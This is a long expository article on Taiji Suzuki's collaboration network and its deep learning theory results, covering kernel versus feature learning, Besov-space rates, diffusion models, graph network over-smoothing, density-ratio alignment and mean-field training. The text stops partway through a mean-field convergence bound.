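# Taiji Suzuki's Students and Collaborators and Their Influence on Deep Learning Theory

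## The people, how they came to work together, and the problem they share

Taiji Suzuki is a professor of mathematical informatics at the University of Tokyo and the director of the Deep Learning Theory Team at RIKEN AIP, Japan's national centre for AI research. Researchers in his field, deep learning theory, try to prove which functions a neural network can represent, how many examples it needs to learn them, and whether gradient descent, the usual training method, will succeed in learning them. Suzuki has worked on these questions with students in Tokyo and, since 2019, with a group of collaborators that began at the University of Toronto.

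### Why a trained network might beat a kernel method

Most of the work is about why a trained neural network often learns from fewer examples than a kernel method does.

A kernel method fits a weighted combination of features that are fixed before training. If the features are $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, the prediction for an input $x$ is $\sum_j a_j\phi_j(x)$, and training chooses only the weights $a_j$. With the usual squared error, this is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima, and statisticians understand it very well.

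A two-layer neural network computes $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is some simple nonlinear function. This is almost the same form as a kernel method, but training can also change the vectors $w_j$, and with them the features. Feature learning means training that changes a network's internal representation to suit the task instead of only reweighting features fixed at the start. If the $w_j$ stay at their random starting values and only the $a_j$ are trained, the network is again a kernel method.

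Less obviously, you can train every weight and still end up with a kernel method. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. If the network is very wide and its starting weights have a suitable scale, each weight has to move only a tiny distance to fit the data, and throughout training

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

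The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, and its features, the gradients at $\theta_0$, are fixed before training. This approximation describes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the weights of a very wide network barely move from their initial values, so the network behaves like a kernel method. The approximation makes proofs about gradient descent much easier. But it explains neural networks as a form of an older method, and if that explanation were complete, there would be no statistical reason to prefer a network to a kernel method.

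The kernel picture leaves out the advantage of learning which directions in the input matter. For example, an input might have 100 coordinates and a label that is a cubic function of its projection onto one unknown direction, a case of what theorists call a single-index model. A kernel method that treats all directions alike has to account for all 171,700 cubic terms in 100 variables, while a learner that can find the direction has to estimate only about 100 numbers and a one-variable curve. Whether gradient descent finds the direction, and how many examples it needs, are much harder questions. If the target has no hidden structure of this kind, learned features lose this advantage, and a well-chosen kernel may do as well as any other method.

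"Beats" needs a yardstick. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Theorists mostly care how it grows with the input dimension $d$, so a method that needs on the order of $d$ examples is a clear winner over one that needs $d^3$, whatever the constants. The other yardstick comes from classical statistics. Fix a class $\mathcal F$ of possible targets and consider

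$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\,\|\hat f-f\|^2,$$

the worst-case error of the best conceivable method $\hat f$ given $n$ examples. A method is minimax optimal if its own worst-case error shrinks with $n$ at this same best rate. The class does a great deal of work in that definition. A kernel method can be minimax optimal over one class and far from optimal over a narrower one, so when a theorem calls a network optimal, the thing to check is "over what?"

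The same contest between kernels and feature learning now arises in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. In the standard toy version, a prompt contains pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$ for a function $f$ that was not in the training data, then one more $x$, and the model has to predict $f(x)$. Transformers trained from scratch on such prompts can learn unseen linear functions, sparse linear functions, two-layer networks and decision trees, according to the survey of earlier work in *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026). The question is then whether the model reweights features it already had or finds new ones that suit the task in the prompt. Theorists outside Tokyo are studying this too. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026),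 from October, compares kernel and feature learners in this setting and cites two of the Suzuki group's papers.

### From Tokyo to Toronto and back

Suzuki came to deep learning from kernel methods. According to researchmap, a Japanese database of researchers' careers, he took his first degree at the University of Tokyo in 2004 and a doctorate there in 2009, then stayed on as an assistant professor. He moved to the Tokyo Institute of Technology as associate professor in 2013, returned to the University of Tokyo at the same rank in 2017, and became full professor in 2024. He has also held his post with the RIKEN team since 2016, alongside his university jobs. Many of his papers from the early part of this period prove learning rates for combinations of kernels, or for estimators of density ratios and tensors. When he turned to the generalization error of deep networks (their error on data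 they did not train on) in a 2018 paper, he described his bound in the title as "from a kernel perspective".

The connection to Toronto came through one person, Denny Wu. Wu's CV is unusual for a learning theorist, with summers spent on fullerenes in a Kyoto chemistry laboratory (2015), on microscopy at the University of Tokyo (2016), and in a RIKEN AIP team other than Suzuki's (2017). In 2018 Wu started a doctorate at Toronto under Jimmy Ba and Murat Erdogdu. Suzuki hosted Wu in Tokyo from June to August 2019 for a project described as "Asymptotic characterization of the generalization error of two-layer neural networks". *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks: An Asymptotic Viewpoint*, by Ba, Erdogdu, Suzuki, Wu and Tianzong Zhang, was then accepted at ICLR 2020. The CV does not link the visit to the paper, but the titles are so similar that there is little doubt the two are connected.

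Wu spent the summer of 2021 at Microsoft Research, working with Greg Yang on wide networks beyond the kernel regime. In 2022, Yang co-authored a paper with Suzuki and the Toronto group on how a single gradient step improves a network's features. On a personal homepage, Wu mentions frequent visits to the University of Tokyo and RIKEN AIP to work with Suzuki.

ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning publications, has 142 entries for Suzuki. The counts below exclude workshop entries, because many are early versions of papers also listed under a main conference. They also exclude preprints and papers in journals the index doesn't cover.

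| Co-author | Papers with Suzuki | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Atsushi Nitanda | 25 | 2017–2025 |
| Denny Wu | 23 | 2020–2025 |
| Kazusato Oko | 14 | 2022–2025 |
| Wei Huang | 13 | 2024–2025 |
| Juno Kim | 7 | 2024–2025 |
| Naoki Nishikawa | 6 | 2022–2025 |
| Jimmy Ba | 5 | 2020–2023 |
| Murat Erdogdu | 5 | 2020–2023 |
| Kenta Oono | 3 | 2019–2020 |
| Shokichi Takakura | 2 | 2023–2024 |
| Jason Lee | 2 | 2024–2025 |

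The rows overlap a lot. Wu is a co-author of every paper that Suzuki wrote with Ba, Erdogdu or Lee, so at least on the published record, the North American half of the network is connected to Tokyo only through Wu. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda wrote ten papers together, nine of them about mean-field training, which treats a wide two-layer network as a distribution of neurons and follows how that distribution moves. The papers with Ba and Erdogdu rely instead on the mathematics of large random matrices. Suzuki and Wu's co-authors changed in 2024. Eight of their joint papers include none of Ba, Erdogdu or Nitanda; all eight date from 2024 or 2025, and each includes Oko, Kim or another young co-author, Yujin Song. The subjects also shift toward targets with hidden low-dimensional structure and toward transformers.

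Wu's publication record, in turn, depends on Suzuki. Excluding workshop entries, ML Anthology lists 35 papers for Wu, and Suzuki is a co-author of 23.

Jason Lee, an American theorist of neural network training, joined in 2024. The first joint paper was Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu (2024), *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, on the kind of hidden-direction problem described above. Its acknowledgements state that the research is unrelated to Wu's work at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but not what that work was or how long it lasted. Ba co-founded the same company and, as Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus*, led its research and safety efforts until announcing his departure on February 10, 2026. Before xAI, Ba was an assistant professor at Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup*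 (2026).

By 2026 some members of the network were working together without Suzuki. Kim and Lee, both now at UC Berkeley, worked with Wu, who is at New York University and the Flatiron Institute, on *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026). They ask how many facts a single training step can store in one weight matrix. When a few facts are common and most are rare, one step of Muon, a recent training algorithm, stores roughly $d$ times as many facts as one step of plain stochastic gradient descent, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors that represent the facts. Students were also still making research visits, as Wu had done as a student. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) has Nuri Mert Vural of Toronto as lead author and Wu as a co-author. Vural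 did the work as an intern at the Flatiron Institute.

### Students, trainees and colleagues

Nitanda has worked with Suzuki the longest of the collaborators counted here. Their first joint papers, starting in 2017, were on optimization methods, and later ones covered boosting and the NTK regime. Around 2021 the two turned to mean-field training, the subject of much of their later work. One 2025 paper applies mean-field theory to averaging several networks into one predictor.

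Oono has had the least typical career. Oono took a master's degree in pure mathematics, helped develop Chainer, an early software framework for deep learning, and then wrote a doctoral thesis under Suzuki between 2019 and 2021. Oono's best-known result from those years is a theorem on how deep graph networks, which operate on nodes and links, can lose the information needed to tell nodes apart. Oono has also been a visiting scientist in the RIKEN team, and in November 2025 left the machine-learning company Preferred Networks for an engineering job at freee, another Japanese company.

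RIKEN's *Deep Learning Theory Team* page lists Oko as a student trainee and Nishikawa as a part-time researcher, and a more recent Japanese version, *深層学習理論チーム*, lists them in the same roles. Oko's 14 papers with Suzuki cover a wider range of topics than those of anyone else of that generation. They address mean-field training, feature learning and in-context learning, and include a proof that diffusion models, which generate much AI imagery, come close to the minimax rate for learning a distribution. Nishikawa started with mean-field networks and has since compared transformers with state space models, a rival architecture that keeps a compressed running summary of the sequence it reads.

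Takakura has written two papers with Suzuki, one on each of the group's two main themes. In the 2023 paper, they study how well transformers can estimate functions of inputs with infinitely many dimensions, and in the 2024 paper, they study mean-field networks through the kernel that training produces. Wei Huang, a research scientist in the RIKEN team, has 13 joint papers in two years, many of them on feature learning in particular architectures.

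Kim came from Seoul National University and was Suzuki's master's student from April 2023 to March 2025, holding a part-time post at RIKEN for most of that time. Seven joint conference papers is a remarkable number for a two-year master's degree. Kim's thesis was on in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning in transformers. Wu hosted a talk by Kim at the Flatiron Institute in March 2025, and Kim began a doctorate at Berkeley that August.

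### Prizes, author order and what the theory is for

Nitanda and Suzuki won an outstanding paper award at the ICLR conference in 2021. Their paper proves optimal learning rates for networks in the NTK regime, where they behave like kernel methods. According to Suzuki's paper list at the University of Tokyo, ICLR gave eight of these awards that year, from 2,997 submissions and 860 accepted papers. Kim had papers selected as oral presentations at ICML in 2024 and at ICLR in 2025. In May 2026 Suzuki gave a keynote at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. His biography in AISTATS's *Keynote* (2026) mentions a JSPS prize, Japan's MEXT Young Scientists' Prize and a 2017 award from the Japan Statistical Society.

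All of this is decent evidence that specialists think well of the group. It is weak evidence about any particular theorem. Conference committees pick their orals and prizewinners within months of submission, before anyone has had much chance to build on a result or to find that its assumptions are too narrow. Acceptance does not even guarantee the proofs. Next to a 2019 ICLR paper of his, Suzuki's list has a note crediting Satoshi Hayakawa with spotting a technical flaw and supplying a proof of the proposition concerned. (It is to Suzuki's credit that he put this where everyone can see it.)

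The records also don't show who had which idea. In many fields the first author did most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory, but mathematicians often list names alphabetically, and this group frequently does. Wu's CV uses an asterisk to mark papers with alphabetical author order or equal contribution. Six of its 15 conference papers with Suzuki have one, including all five with Ba. The 2024 paper by Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu also lists its authors alphabetically. So Ba's being listed first on the one-gradient-step paper is no reason to credit Ba with the idea, and for much of this work, "Suzuki's theorem" means a theorem that several people proved together.

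On its Japanese page, the RIKEN team describes the practical question behind its theory as how to learn more accurately from less data. In the English version, it describes the aim as understanding complex learning systems in order to "leverage the insights to construct new machine learning techniques and apply them". Two of Suzuki's 2025 papers, one with Rei Higuchi on language models and one with Ryotaro Kawata, Oko and Nitanda on diffusion models, have "aligning" or "alignment" in their titles. Both use the word in the narrow technical sense of adjusting a trained model so that its outputs fit a stated preference or objective, and they give a statistical or convergence guarantee for the adjustment.

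## Theorems on what networks can represent and how much data they need

Many of the group's theorems bound what a network of a given size can express, or the error of the network that fits the data best. They assume that somebody has found that network, but gradient descent might not find it.

### Functions that are rough in some places and smooth in others

A kernel method works at the same resolution everywhere. If the target function is mostly flat with one sharp spike, a resolution fine enough for the spike wastes data on the flat part. Suzuki's *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018, ICLR 2019) showed that a deep network can avoid this waste.

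The theorem concerns Besov spaces, a family of function classes that allows uneven smoothness. For a function $f$ on $[0,1]^d$, let $\Delta_h^r f$ be its $r$-th finite difference for a shift $h$ (for $r=1$, this is just $f(x+h)-f(x)$), and let

$$w_{r,p}(f,t)=\sup_{\|h\|\le t}\|\Delta_h^r f\|_p .$$

Roughly, $f$ belongs to the Besov space $B^s_{p,q}$ if $w_{r,p}(f,t)$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^s$ when $t$ goes to zero, with $r$ the first whole number above $s$. So $s$ measures smoothness, and $p$ controls how roughness in different places adds up. With $p=\infty$ the worst spot counts, and $f$ has to be smooth everywhere. With $p=1$ only the total counts, so $f$ can have a spike, or for low $s$ even a jump, as long as the rough region is small. (The third number, $q$, is a finer adjustment that doesn't affect the rates below.)

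Given $n$ noisy observations of $f$, the best-fitting ReLU network of a suitable size (ReLU is the nonlinearity $\max(x,0)$) has an expected squared error of at most order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}(\log n)^2 .$$

Apart from the logarithms, this is the minimax rate.

The proof balances two errors. A sum of $N$ bump-shaped functions, chosen to suit $f$ and narrow where $f$ is rough, approximates $f$ with a squared error of about $N^{-2s/d}$. A ReLU network can approximate each bump almost perfectly with a modest number of layers, so a network with roughly $N$ nonzero weights does about as well as the sum. But estimating $N$ weights from $n$ noisy examples adds an error of about $N/n$. The two errors are equal when $N=n^{d/(2s+d)}$, which gives the rate. The right network size therefore depends on $s$, which is unknown in practice. Suzuki calls the result an "ideal" bound, valid if one can compute the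 best fit.

Kernel ridge regression, nearest-neighbour averaging and several other classical methods are linear estimators, meaning that their prediction is a weighted sum of the observed labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Suzuki takes a lower bound on the error of all such methods from older statistical work by David Donoho and others. The bound covers one-dimensional inputs, and for $p=1$ it is $n^{-(2s-1)/(2s)}$. The last two columns below give the factor by which the data must grow to cut the error a hundredfold, ignoring constants and logarithms.

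| Target ($d=1$, $p=1$) | Network's rate | Best linear rate | More data, network | More data, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| $s=3$ | $n^{-6/7}$ | $n^{-5/6}$ | 215 times | 251 times |

So the advantage is large for rough targets and close to nothing for smooth ones, at least in one dimension.

*Deep Learning Theory* (Suzuki, 2024), a set of lecture slides, uses step functions with three jumps to show why linear estimators do worse than deep networks. The average of two such functions can have six jumps, the average of four can have twelve, and so on. A linear estimator's systematic error on an average of two targets is the average of its errors on each, so its worst-case error over three-jump functions is at least as large as its worst-case error over all these averages. In effect, it has to handle a much larger class of functions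 than the three-jump ones. In this example its error falls like $1/\sqrt n$, while a deep network's falls like $1/n$.

As Suzuki notes, a method from the 1990s that shrinks small wavelet coefficients to zero also reaches the minimax rate over many of these spaces in one dimension, so the theorem does not show that deep networks beat classical statistics. The key is to choose features after seeing the data, and neural networks are one way to do so.

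### Inputs with many coordinates

For $s=3$, the network's rate is $n^{-3/4}$ in two dimensions. In 100 dimensions it is about $n^{-0.057}$, and halving the error takes about 200,000 times as much data. No method can improve on this rate over the whole Besov space, so a faster rate requires stronger assumptions about the target.

The same paper also considers "mixed" smoothness, which also limits how fast the function changes when several coordinates move together. The rate then becomes $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$ times a power of $\log n$, and the dimension $d$ appears only in that power. This logarithmic factor can still be very large. For $s=1$ and $d=100$ the power is at least 66, and with a million examples $(\log n)^{66}$ exceeds $10^{75}$. For some of these spaces, Suzuki gives a second bound with no $d$ in any exponent. It is about $n^{-0.45}$ for $s=1$, which is much better in this case.

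Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, let the smoothness differ by direction instead. If $f$ has smoothness $s_i$ along coordinate $i$, and $\tilde s$ is defined by $1/\tilde s=\sum_i 1/s_i$, the rate is $n^{-2\tilde s/(2\tilde s+1)}$. When all the $s_i$ are equal, this is the old rate. A coordinate along which $f$ barely changes has a very large $s_i$, so it adds almost nothing to the sum.

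The gap between networks and kernel methods is also much wider here than in one dimension. For a target that depends on one unknown direction in $d$ dimensions, Suzuki's slides give rates, with $p=1$, of $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$ for a deep network and $n^{-(2s+d)/(2s+2d)}$ for linear estimators. For $s=3$ and $d=100$, cutting the error a hundredfold requires 215 times as much data for the network, as before, and about 7,700 times as much for a linear estimator. The theorem assumes, though, that the best-fitting network has already found the direction.

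Takakura and Suzuki (2023), in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, extend the idea to inputs of unlimited length. The input is an infinite sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, and so is the output. Shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Again each input coordinate has its own smoothness, and a low value marks an important coordinate. Takakura and Suzuki assume that few coordinates are important and that distant tokens matter less. The error rate then has the same form as Suzuki and Nitanda's and doesn't depend on the length of the input or output. For example, if the $j$-th most important coordinate has smoothness $2j^2$, the infinite sum $\sum_j 1/(2j^2)$ is about 0.82, and the error falls roughly as $n^{-0.71}$. The transformer needs only finitely many weights because it applies the same ones at every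 position.

In a second theorem, the important tokens can be in different places in different inputs, as happens when someone inserts a filler word into a sentence. The rate stays the same up to logarithmic factors. The construction uses one layer to score the tokens by importance and later attention layers to pick out the important ones one at a time.

As evidence that few tokens matter, Takakura and Suzuki masked patches in two photographs of zebras and found that a trained image model still recognized the animal with about 90% of the patches gone. This is weak evidence because at each step they chose the patch whose removal kept the correct answer most probable. They therefore showed that some small set of patches is enough for recognition, but not that the model relies on few patches. They also assume an exact minimizer of the training loss, which they say is difficult to compute in practice.

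### Diffusion models as estimators

A diffusion model learns a distribution from samples. It adds noise to the data until only noise remains, then learns to reverse the process. Reversing it requires the score $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, the direction in which the density of the noised data at time $t$ rises fastest. A network estimates the score from the $n$ training samples.

In *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023), Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki assume that the true density lies in a Besov space of smoothness $s$ on a $d$-dimensional cube, stays above some positive constant there, and is very smooth near the edges. With $n$ training samples, the total variation distance (the largest disagreement about the probability of any event) between the true distribution and the one the diffusion model generates then falls as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithms. A matching lower bound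 holds for every estimator.

They also get the best possible rate in Wasserstein distance, $n^{-(s+1)/(2s+d)}$, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This result requires changing the method to use a separate network for each of several time intervals. The score is hardest to estimate near the end of the backward run, when little noise is left, but errors there can move a sample only a short way. Separate networks for the earlier stages reduce the errors that matter more. The paper suggests that ordinary training of a single network might do something similar implicitly, but doesn't prove it.

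The theorem assumes that training finds a score network that exactly minimizes the loss among networks of limited size. The size limit is important because it keeps the network from fitting the score of the training sample almost perfectly. An earlier bound by Valentin De Bortoli assumed such a fit, and its rate of $n^{-1/d}$ cannot improve even if the true density is very smooth.

An optimal rate can still be very slow. Small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels, and with $s=3$ in 784 dimensions, halving the total variation error would take about $10^{79}$ times as much data. Image generators must therefore work because of some structure beyond smoothness. Oko and colleagues take a first step toward accounting for such structure by proving a faster rate when the data lie on a low-dimensional plane.

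### How deep graph networks lose information

Oono's theorem on graph networks is a negative result. A graph convolutional network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. Practitioners had noticed that accuracy often drops after a few layers and that the nodes' features become hard to tell apart, an effect known as over-smoothing. Existing theory covered only linear networks. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (Oono and Suzuki, 2019) extended the theory to networks with ReLU.

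Let $X^{(l)}$ be the matrix of node features after $l$ layers, with one row per node. Each layer computes

$$X^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}(P\,X^{(l)}W_l),$$

where $W_l$ holds the trained weights and $P$ does the mixing. To build $P$, take the graph's adjacency matrix, link every node to itself, and divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. The largest eigenvalue of $P$ is 1, and it occurs once for each connected component of the graph. Two numbers then control the result:

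- $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues of $P$. It is always below 1, and it is small when the graph mixes quickly, as dense graphs do.
- $s$ is the largest singular value of any weight matrix $W_l$, meaning the most that any layer's weights can stretch a vector.

Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of feature matrices whose columns are combinations of the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. In such a matrix, two nodes in the same component with the same degree have identical features, so nothing computed from it can separate them. The theorem is

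$$\mathrm{dist}(X^{(l)},\mathcal M)\le (s\lambda)^l\,\mathrm{dist}(X^{(0)},\mathcal M).$$

In each layer, mixing by $P$ shrinks the signal's distance from $\mathcal M$ by a factor of at least $1/\lambda$, the weights stretch it by a factor of at most $s$, and ReLU cannot increase it, because the eigenvectors that define $\mathcal M$ have no negative entries.

In a ring of four nodes, each node has three links, counting its link to itself, so $P$ replaces each feature by the average over a node and its two neighbours. The eigenvalues of $P$ are $1$, $1/3$, $1/3$ and $-1/3$, so $\lambda=1/3$. If $s=2$, then $s\lambda=2/3$, and after ten layers at most 1.7% of the original distance remains. Because all four nodes have the same degree, the remaining signal is almost the same at every node. If $s$ is 3 or more, the bound no longer guarantees any shrinkage. If $s$ is below 1, everything shrinks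 to zero, including the signal inside $\mathcal M$.

The practical advice is therefore to keep the weights large enough that $s>1/\lambda$. Oono and Suzuki tested this on Cora, a standard network of paper citations, but first had to add random links to raise $1/\lambda$ from about 1.0036 to 1.11. On this noisier graph, networks with $s$ above the threshold beat those below it at almost every depth, and networks scaled to $s=10$ beat those with no scaling. During ordinary training of a three-layer network, $s$ stayed above the threshold.

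The experiment agrees with the theorem, but it required extra links, which shows that the theorem explains little about real graphs. At $s=1$ on the original Cora, $s\lambda$ is about 0.996, and the bound takes roughly 190 layers to fall by half, while the drop in accuracy that prompted the work appears after far fewer layers. Oono and Suzuki acknowledge that real graphs are often sparse and that the theorem then applies to "very limited" networks.

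Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021), in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, went further and argued that over-smoothing is often not the reason deep graph networks perform poorly. They found that these networks, properly trained, can reach very high accuracy on the training data, which would be impossible if the layers had erased the differences between nodes. But the networks did poorly on new data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since trained weights can exceed the threshold, but it means the theorem explains much less of the poor performance.

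Oono and Suzuki left open whether residual connections, which carry earlier features forward past a layer, would help. They guessed that they might not, by analogy with random walks, where a walker that sometimes stands still reaches the same equilibrium, only later. The guess was tentative, because a 56-layer graph network with residual connections had performed well, and it turned out to be wrong for at least one common design. In *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (ICLR 2025), Scholkemper and colleagues proved that, in networks without the nonlinearity, feeding the initial features back in at every layer stops the collapse. Batch normalization, which rescales each feature across the nodes, also prevents a complete collapse.

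### Aligning a language model by estimating a ratio

Many standard methods for tuning language models on human preferences rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on $r(y_1)-r(y_2)$. No such scores can represent a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If real preferences are cyclic like this, a method built on Bradley–Terry converges to the wrong answer however much data it gets.

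Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, avoid the model altogether. Their data are single responses with the label "preferred" or "unpreferred", with no need for pairs. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the distributions of the two kinds of response to a prompt, and assume that the original model is a mixture of them, $p_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-$, with the same $t$ for every prompt. Then

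$$\frac{p^-}{p^+}=\frac{1}{1-t}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p^+}-\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

If we replace $p^+$ on the right with the model being trained, $p_\theta$, the language model itself becomes an estimate of the ratio on the left. Training then amounts to logistic regression that separates preferred from unpreferred responses.

"Statistically consistent" here means that $p_\theta$ converges to $p^+$ as both sets of labelled responses grow, provided that the model class contains $p^+$. The squared error falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller set. But the bound also has a factor $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any response it can produce. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, which makes this factor at least about $10^{60}$. The bound is therefore too large to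 guarantee anything for a realistic amount of data.

The target $p^+$ is also modest. It is the distribution you get by sampling from the original model and discarding the responses that annotators reject. If they accept half of the responses, a perfectly trained model gives no response more than twice its original probability.

Higuchi and Suzuki tested the method on four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On four of five benchmarks, it matched or beat KTO and BCO, two other methods that learn from unpaired labels. KTO was slightly ahead on the fifth, AlpacaEval, which comes closest to testing preference directly. When paired data was split into single responses, the new method did about as well as DPO, a popular Bradley–Terry method that could use the pairs. The plain loss caused spikes in the gradients, so for the experiments they wrapped it in a function that damps large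 values, and the consistency theorem doesn't cover this damped loss.

*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$, which cannot exceed $1/t$, instead of $p^-/p^+$, which can grow without limit. Training is then stable without the damping, the consistency proof applies to the loss used in training, and the factor $1/m_+^2$ disappears. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and unpaired data, the AlpacaEval win rate was 9.3% for KTO, 15.7% for Higuchi and Suzuki's method and 17.3% for the new one. On a second dataset, where every prompt had both a good and a bad response, the two ratio methods performed about equally well. Both still assume a constant $t$, although a model surely gives more good answers to easy prompts than to hard ones.

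Both methods come from work that Suzuki did long before turning to language models. Around 2010, he and others, including Masashi Sugiyama and Takafumi Kanamori, developed ways to estimate the ratio of two densities directly, instead of estimating each density and dividing. A 2012 paper by Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori unified many such estimators under one family of loss functions, and Higuchi and Suzuki use that family with a language model inside it. The bounded ratio in the repair comes from a 2013 paper that Suzuki also co-authored.

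## Theorems and simulations on how gradient training finds features

*Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2020) proves that, for a network in the NTK regime, one pass of averaged stochastic gradient descent over $T$ examples achieves a squared error of order $T^{-2r\beta/(2r\beta+1)}$, which is the minimax rate. Here $r$ measures how simple the target is in the kernel's terms, and $\beta$ measures how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. The proof requires a width exponential in $T$, and the guarantee is useful only if the kernel's fixed features already suit the target.

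If they don't, training has to change the features, and a proof has to follow the weights as they move.

### What one gradient step does

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of a single gradient step in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. Their two-layer network has inner weights $w_i$, outer weights $a_i$ and an extra factor of $1/\sqrt N$ in front, where $N$ is the width. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and $N$, the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion. Starting from random weights, they take one step on the $w_i$ with the $a_i$ frozen. Then they fit the $a_i$ on fresh examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

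The network's output starts close to zero, so the first step moves $w_i$ in proportion to

$$a_i\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j .$$

The factor $\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)$ varies between examples, but its average is about the same for every neuron. If we replace it by that average, all the neurons move along the same vector, $\frac1n\sum_j y_jx_j$, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of $a_i$, so the whole update is a rank-one matrix. Ba and colleagues proved that the error of this approximation is smaller than the update by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

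For Gaussian inputs, the average of $y\,x$ points along $\beta$, the direction of the best linear approximation to the target. The new weight matrix is the old random one plus a "spike" that points partly along $\beta$ and partly along sampling noise. Let $s$ be the step size times the linear coefficients of the activation and the target. If there are as many neurons as input dimensions and far more examples than either, the squared cosine between $\beta$ and the leading singular vector of the new weights is $1-1/s^2$ when $s>1$ and zero otherwise. At $s=2$ it is 0.75. If the target has no linear part, $s$ is zero at any step size and the spike is pure noise.

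How much the new features help depends on the step size. If it stays constant as the network grows, individual weights barely change. Ridge regression on the new features then beats ridge regression on the random ones, but it cannot beat the best linear function of the raw inputs. (For prediction, the nonlinear features behave like linear ones with added noise.) For odd activations such as tanh, this limit holds after any fixed number of small steps. Random features, the NTK and rotationally symmetric kernels have the same limit when $n$ is proportional to $d$.

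A step size of order $\sqrt N$ changes each neuron's input by about as much as its initial size. Neuron $i$ then receives roughly $\kappa_i z+\xi_i$, where $z=\beta\cdot x$ is the projection the target depends on, $\kappa_i$ depends on $a_i$, and $\xi_i$ is left over from the random initialization. Averaging many neurons with similar $\kappa_i$ removes $\xi_i$ and leaves a smooth function of $z$. If the target is close to such a function, ridge regression can find that function. When the target is $\mathrm{erf}(z)$ and the activation is erf, $\kappa=\sqrt3$ gives an exact match, and the test error is of order $d/n$, which goes to zero as $n/d$ grows. When both are tanh, the network still has lower test error than every linear function once $n/d$ is large enough.

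The improvement is modest. A linear function already explains about 91% of the variance of the erf target, so the large step can help only with the other 9%. Ba and colleagues also stress that most targets will need more than one step. Fitting the second layer on fresh data also differs from ordinary training, which uses the same examples for both layers, although it resembles pretraining on one dataset and fitting a final layer on another. In *Feature learning in two-layer neural networks under structured data*, Wu lists two follow-up papers from 2023 that study inputs that themselves have hidden structure.

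### Training a whole distribution of neurons

Mean-field theory makes it possible to follow training to the end. It describes a network by the distribution $q$ of its neurons' weights. The network's prediction is the average $f_q(x)=\mathbb E_{w\sim q}[h_w(x)]$, where $h_w$ is the output of a neuron with weights $w$. The usual loss is not convex in the weights, but $f_q$ is linear in $q$, so a loss that is convex in the prediction is also convex in $q$ and has no bad local minima.

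Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, minimize

$$\mathcal L(q)=F(q)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{w\sim q}[\log q(w)],$$

where $F$ is the loss plus a penalty on large weights. The second term is the negative entropy of $q$, which penalizes crowding the neurons together. Nobody has to compute it, because adding Gaussian noise to every gradient step has the same effect. This noisy gradient descent, in the limit of infinite width and tiny steps, is mean-field Langevin dynamics. If $q_*$ is the optimum, then after training time $t$

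$$\mathcal L(q_t)-\mathcal L(q_*)\le e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}\,\bigl(\mathcal L(q_0)-\mathcal L(q_*)\bigr).$$

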